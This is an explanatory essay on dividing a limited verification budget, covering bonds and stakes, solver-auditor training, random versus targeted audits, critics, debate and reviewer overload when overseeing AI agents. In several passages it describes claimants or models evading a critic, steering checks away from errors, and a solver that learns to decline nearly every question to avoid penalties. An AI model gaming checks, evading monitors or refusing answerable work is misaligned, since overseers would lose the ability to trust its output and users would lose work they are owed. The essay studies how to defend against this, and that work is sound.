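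Some claims are easier to settle than others. *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) would let an AI developer stake money on a claim, such as that its model rejects prohibited content. A challenger could win by producing a single prohibited answer. Ordinary prediction markets can settle forecasts by waiting for the event. Waiting can't show whether a past fare cut caused a rise in ridership, so *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes paying traders for evidence as well as predictions, and settling the market on the evidence they submit. A language model would judge that evidence, so traders would have a reason to write whatever the model is likely to accept.

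Bonds also favour whoever has more money. A company that put $1 million behind a misleading report would silence any critic who couldn't match it. On Arbitrum, honest parties can pool their funds to match a large bond, and users have a strong reason to contribute because their own savings are at risk. Each of a city's bus passengers has much less at stake, and few would contribute to a fund for challenging a consultancy.

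### Stakes for models in training

A model in training owns nothing, so a bond can only be a number that developers subtract from its reward. They can give every model the same stake, which removes the advantage of wealth. But training responds only to penalties that are applied. A small chance of a ruinous fine might deter a person, but it has no effect on a model that is never caught during training.

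Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained a solver and an auditor with rewards of this kind. The auditor earns R for catching a wrong answer, pays c for each audit, and loses a further F if the answer was right. The balance point is the one from the inspection game, with a term for false alarms. The share of wrong answers is

(c + F) / (R + F)

With an audit cost of c = 10, a reward of R = 200 for catching a wrong answer and no penalty for false alarms, the share of wrong answers at the balance point is again 5 per cent. A false-alarm penalty of 50 raises it to 24 per cent, because the auditor then audits only if wrong answers are much more common. Punishing the solver more harshly, like requiring a larger bond, makes the auditor check less often at the balance point.

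Agarwal and colleagues also found that gradual training doesn't settle at this balance, so they added a controller that keeps trying different combinations of rewards and favours those that produce the results the developers want. In a small demonstration, the developers' own scale gave 1 point for a correct answer that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a wrong answer it caught, 0.1 if the solver declined to answer, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a wrong answer the auditor missed.

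On programming problems, the method reduced a small Qwen model's false answers by up to 52 per cent compared with the best alternative Agarwal and colleagues tried. On a separate set of problems, the reduction was 32 per cent compared with training on a fixed reward. When they trained a solver without an auditor, it ended up declining almost every question. A model that avoids punishment this way also withholds correct answers it could have given, as an honest author does when the bond is too high. For questions where no test can show who was right, they suggest using a debate to decide, which would introduce the problems of judging debates.

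Other recent work adds stakes after models are trained. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) has models bet play money on their forecasts, which turns their confidence into a number that other software can use. In AITRAP, an online society of AI agents, an agent can register a claim about a pattern it has noticed, and others can stake something of value on a challenge. *How a Prediction Dies* (2026) follows a claim there over nine days in October 2026. The organisers changed the incentives twice in that time, so it is hard to tell what effect any one set of incentives had.

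A market of models may also contain far fewer independent opinions than traders. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 1,000 agents running on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The estimate comes from yes-or-no questions about common misconceptions, where models may be unusually likely to make the same mistake. Mixing different models made their errors much less alike. If every trader shares the claimant's mistake, a false claim can keep a high, stable price, and nobody expects to profit by challenging it.

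## How to divide a verifier's budget

Rewards and bonds can attract challengers, but an overseer still has limited time to check claims and settle disputes. How much the overseer can achieve in that time depends on which claims it checks, how thoroughly it checks them, and what it requires of the claimant beforehand.

In an invented example, the city office receives a report of 80 claims, two of them false. Each check takes ten minutes and always shows whether a claim is true. The office has time for 20 checks, a little over three hours.

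| What the office does | Checks used | Chance of finding a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Checks claims at random | 20 | 44% |
| Checks the claims that a critic flags | About 10 | 91% |
| Checks the flagged claims, then others at random | 20 | 94% |
| Accepts only 20 claims and checks them all | 20 | 100%, if any are false |
| Accepts only a conclusion that 19 false claims could not overturn | 10 | At least 95%, if the conclusion is false |

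By the sampling formula, 20 random checks miss both errors 56 per cent of the time. If half of all such reports are free of errors, Bańka and Chudziak's formula for a passed check gives the office only 64 per cent confidence that a report that passes has none.

The critic in the table flags each false claim with probability 0.7 and also flags eight true ones. If its misses are independent, it misses both false claims 9 per cent of the time (0.3²). If both claims came from the same misleading source, it might miss them together up to 30 per cent of the time.

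Limiting the report to 20 claims lets the office check them all, but the office then gets only a quarter of the material. If the consultancy splits its work into four short reports, the office needs 80 checks again. The limit helps most when it makes the consultancy choose the claims that matter.

The last row concerns a robust argument, one whose conclusion would survive 19 false claims. Its conclusion could be false only if at least 20 claims, a quarter of the report, were false, and ten random checks would then almost certainly find at least one of them. The checks would probably miss the two errors in the example, but two errors could not change the conclusion.

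When the consultancy has posted a bond, a 44 per cent chance of detection deters a lie only if the bond exceeds about 1.3 times the gain from lying. With the critic's 91 per cent chance of detection, a bond worth a tenth of the gain is enough.

### Random or targeted checks

Targeted checks find more errors per hour than random ones until the claimant learns what the overseer looks for. A consultancy with access to the same critic could run it on a draft and remove the false claims it flags. The critic would then flag only eight true claims, and an office that checked only flagged claims would never find an error. If the office spent its other 12 checks at random on the remaining 72 claims, it would find one 31 per cent of the time.

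Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, calculate what such a mixture can guarantee. In their example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap. An organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random and checks it correctly 90 per cent of the time. To have at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a faulty schedule, the organiser needs 332 passed checks.

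If only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the model's answers, the number rises to 1,663. The follow-up questions may find a conflict sooner. But the guarantee has to hold even if the model steers all of them away from the conflict, so only the random checks count towards it.

The organiser needs more than 100 checks mainly because random draws can repeat a requirement. By the same calculation, an organiser who never made a mistake would still need 299 random draws, but only 95 if they crossed off each requirement after checking it. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking all 100 requirements once, without error, would settle the question. A person sampling from a fixed list should therefore avoid repeats.

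Random checks also reveal what a critic misses. Agarwal and colleagues include hidden random reviews of answers that the auditor did not flag, so that developers can see the auditor's mistakes. In the 80-claim example, the remaining random checks would find about nine missed errors in every 100 reports. If consultancies learned to evade the critic completely, the checks would find about 33, and the office would know to replace the critic.

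One experiment with AI agents suggests, on weak evidence, that very light auditing can be enough. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one copy of GPT-4.1 propose financial trades and another approve or reject them. The proposer supported each trade with up to four claims, for example that it stayed within the risk limit. Audits covered 30 per cent of proposals. When each audit checked one random claim, 0.6 per cent of the approved trades broke the rules, compared with 1 per cent when it checked all four. The difference was within the normal variation between runs.

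Bańka and Chudziak attribute the low rate to the threat of a spot check. But the one-claim audits never caught anything, and in their main experiment bad approvals stayed below 1 per cent even without audits, so the proposer may have been unlikely to lie anyway. Their audits were also always correct. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies for agents that do try to cheat, but leaves open what to do when checks are noisy or incomplete.

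### Many quick checks or a few thorough ones

The office could spend two and a half minutes on each of the 80 claims instead of ten minutes on each of 20. If a quick look catches half of all errors, the office has a 75 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two, compared with 44 per cent for the thorough checks. If it catches only a quarter, the two methods are equally good. Quick checks work poorly against a claimant who knows that nobody will open the sources, because the claimant can make every false claim look right at a glance.

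An overseer can also use quick checks to decide where to look more closely. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, analyses a cheap screen of K items followed by thorough checks of the B most promising. The information gained is at most roughly proportional to

Bp + c√(JKB)

Here p is the share of items that would prove informative, J measures how well the screen recognises them, and c is a constant of at most 0.59. The first term is the yield from B random checks, and the second is the extra yield from screening. Because of the square root, an overseer with a fixed number of thorough checks must screen four times as many items to double the extra yield. Even that gain requires a few items to score far above the rest. You's analysis assumes that nobody is trying to fool the screen.

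A person who makes mistakes may do better with several easy checks than with one hard check of the whole claim. Zhang and colleagues consider someone checking a claimed product of two 20-by-20 matrices (grids of numbers). Repeating the multiplication takes 15,600 arithmetic operations. A shortcut, Freivalds' check, multiplies the matrices by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. Each check catches a wrong product at least half the time, and five take 11,700 operations.

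| Method | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 8.9% |

Zhang and colleagues wanted these rates to be at most 5 and 10 per cent. Only the five checks meet both limits. With four, the person would accept too many wrong products, and with six they would mistakenly reject too many right ones. The figures depend on how demanding each task is assumed to be. If the full multiplication were half as demanding, it would also meet both limits.

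Checks also have to be more thorough when true claims are rare. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study AI systems that generate possible discoveries and keep those that a verifier accepts. Suppose the verifier accepts every genuine discovery, and at most a tenth of what it accepts may be wrong. If one candidate in ten is genuine, then by their formula the verifier can accept at most 1.2 per cent of the wrong ones. If one in a hundred is genuine, it can accept at most 0.11 per cent of them.

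### Finding flaws or judging them

More computing can find more possible flaws, but someone must have time to judge them. In the 80-claim example, adding a second, independent critic raises the chance of finding a false claim to 99 per cent. If the two critics raise different false alarms, the office has 16 to dismiss, which fits within its 20 checks. A third critic brings the false alarms to 24. If the office then checks 20 flagged claims at random, its chance of finding an error falls to about 95 per cent. It could avoid this by starting with claims that more than one critic flagged, or by paying for more staff time.

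People also judge less carefully as requests pile up. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who must approve or reject an AI agent's actions. Each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one without looking. The safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions, which saves attention for the dangerous ones.

Correct warnings can overload people too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how long a company's staff take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor correctly flags it. If a surge of flags lengthens that time, more detection won't help. The paper also proposes that companies separately report the flags that AI agents resolve without human review.

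When models both do the work and check it, developers have to divide computing between the two tasks. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) gave models a fixed computing budget for mathematics problems. The models could generate many solutions and take the most common answer, or generate fewer solutions and check each one. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks could use as much computing as 65 unchecked solutions.

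For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, checking took eight times as much computing to match voting and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 per cent, although checking helped more on hard problems. Singhi and colleagues found that, when the budget is large enough for both, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. At a ratio of two, an eightfold increase in the budget would allow about four times as many solutions and twice as many checks of each.

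Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate checking system in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* The system rewrites an answer as a series of steps, has language models judge each step, and either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The table shows the results for its stronger set of models.

| Test | Right without checking | Certified answers that were right | Share of attempts certified |
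|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.3% | 87.6% | 35.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 48.9% | 94.7% | 21.1% |
| Easier mathematics (MATH-500) | 96.7% | 98.5% | 86.7% |

Checking greatly improved accuracy on the harder tests, but the system certified only a minority of attempts. Most of the others ended in technical errors rather than a decision to decline. The easier test left little room for improvement. Gupta and colleagues then tried voting among eight solutions to each science question, which used about as many output tokens as the checking system. On the 35 per cent of questions with the most agreement, 82.9 per cent of the answers were right. Checking scored 4.8 points higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

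In a separate run, 52 of 88 completed problems ended before any judge saw the argument because the system failed to write the steps in the required form. An overseer who treated every refusal as a sign of bad reasoning would often be wrong.

Voting can't replace an overseer's checks on a single report, and it fails when most attempts share a mistake. But these experiments show that extra checks should be compared with other uses of the same computing, and that choosing more carefully what to check can reduce the number needed. In Qu's (2026) *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, a program first discarded steps that broke explicit rules. A learned score then ranked the rest, and the system used more verifier calls where the choice was uncertain. On mathematics problems, the system was more accurate than majority voting and two other standard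 methods, with 44 per cent fewer verifier calls.

The best split between generating and checking candidates varies by task. Avestimehr and colleagues explain in a remark, not a theorem, that it depends on how well a system can rank candidates before checking them. If the system checks every candidate, at $1 to generate each one and $99 to check it, $10,000 covers 100 candidates. Free generation would add only one more, but halving the price of a check would raise the total to 198.

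### Equal coverage or higher stakes first

Checking every claim at the same rate makes sense if every error does about the same harm. Suppose ten of the 80 claims support the report's main recommendation, and an undetected error in any of them would cost the city $100,000. An undetected error in one of the other 70 would cost $1,000. If the two errors are equally likely to be in any of the claims, 20 random checks leave an average loss of about $20,000. Checking all ten important claims and ten of the others reduces the average loss to about $1,500.

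A deliberate liar will choose the claims where lying pays best. By the condition for deterrence, a bond of S deters a lie worth G if the chance of a check is above

G / (G + S)

With a bond of $10,000, the office must check a claim worth $10,000 to the consultancy at least half the time, but a claim worth $1,000 only 9 per cent of the time. At these rates, ten of the larger claims and 70 of the smaller ones take about 11 checks on average. Spreading all 20 checks evenly gives every claim a 25 per cent chance of being checked, which is more than necessary for the small claims but too low for the large ones.

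*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) likewise allows a different audit rate for each kind of information an applicant might falsify. It treats the size of the penalty as a separate choice, because a classifier may also accuse honest applicants.

An overseer may not know in advance where errors are most likely. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes an algorithm that uses the results of human checks, as work proceeds, to estimate how reliable an AI system is on each task, then directs more of a fixed budget to the tasks that need it most. A claimant who can see the pattern of checks may move its errors elsewhere, so some checks should be random.

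### Matching the checks to the claim

For a claim with a formal proof, people should spend their time on the statement and its definitions. If all 80 claims came with Lean proofs, the office could use its 20 checks on the statements its decision depends on. Approval by language models gives much less assurance. In Gupta and colleagues' science test, outside models accepted only 61 to 68 per cent of the certified arguments as valid, though 88 per cent had reached the right answer.

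In the example, ten random checks are enough if the conclusion is robust. The office could use the other ten to find out whether the evidence is independent. If 20 of the claims rely on the same database, one fault in it could overturn the conclusion.

Randomly checking a small part of a conjunctive argument, in which every step must hold, achieves little. When critics can find the flaws, the overseer should put computing power into critics until their objections fill most of the judges' time, and keep a few random checks. If the 80 claims were steps in such an argument, passing both the critic and the remaining random checks would raise the office's confidence in the argument from 50 to 94 per cent.

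More spending may achieve very little when reviewers rarely notice flaws. Suppose the critic is no help, and a person who examines a false step notices the problem only one time in ten. Reviewing all 80 steps, at four times the office's budget, would find an error 19 per cent of the time. Finding none would raise confidence only from 50 to 55 per cent.

If the stakes call for 80 per cent confidence, the office would need seven complete reviews, or 560 checks, even if every reviewer's mistakes were independent. An office that can make only 20 checks would have to refuse the claim even if it passed them all, so it should refuse it at the start and spend the time on another report.

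Before adding more review, an overseer can test whether its judges can tell true answers from false ones. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended an answer and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned it. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted without change 67 per cent of the right initial answers and 15 per cent of the wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25 per cent of the right ones and 32 per cent of the wrong ones, so its approval is no reason to believe an answer to questions like those.

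The office can refuse a claim without calling it false, and can ask for a formal proof, several independent lines of evidence or a narrower claim that someone can test. For example, it could cut fares on a few bus routes and compare them with similar routes. A trial takes months, and some honest claimants won't be able to put what they know into a checkable form. The city then loses the use of a true claim, but it avoids relying on an argument that nobody can assess.

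Limiting how much claimants may submit can also delay a backlog for longer than hiring more reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) examines this for fields where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, an office that can review 400 reports a month and now receives 100 would reach capacity in two years if submissions doubled every year. Doubling the staff would add one year, while slowing the growth so that submissions double every two years would add two. *Flow-by-Flow* proposes attaching a cost to each submission beyond the ordinary limit and tying it to the submitter's identity, so that nobody can clear a large batch at once.
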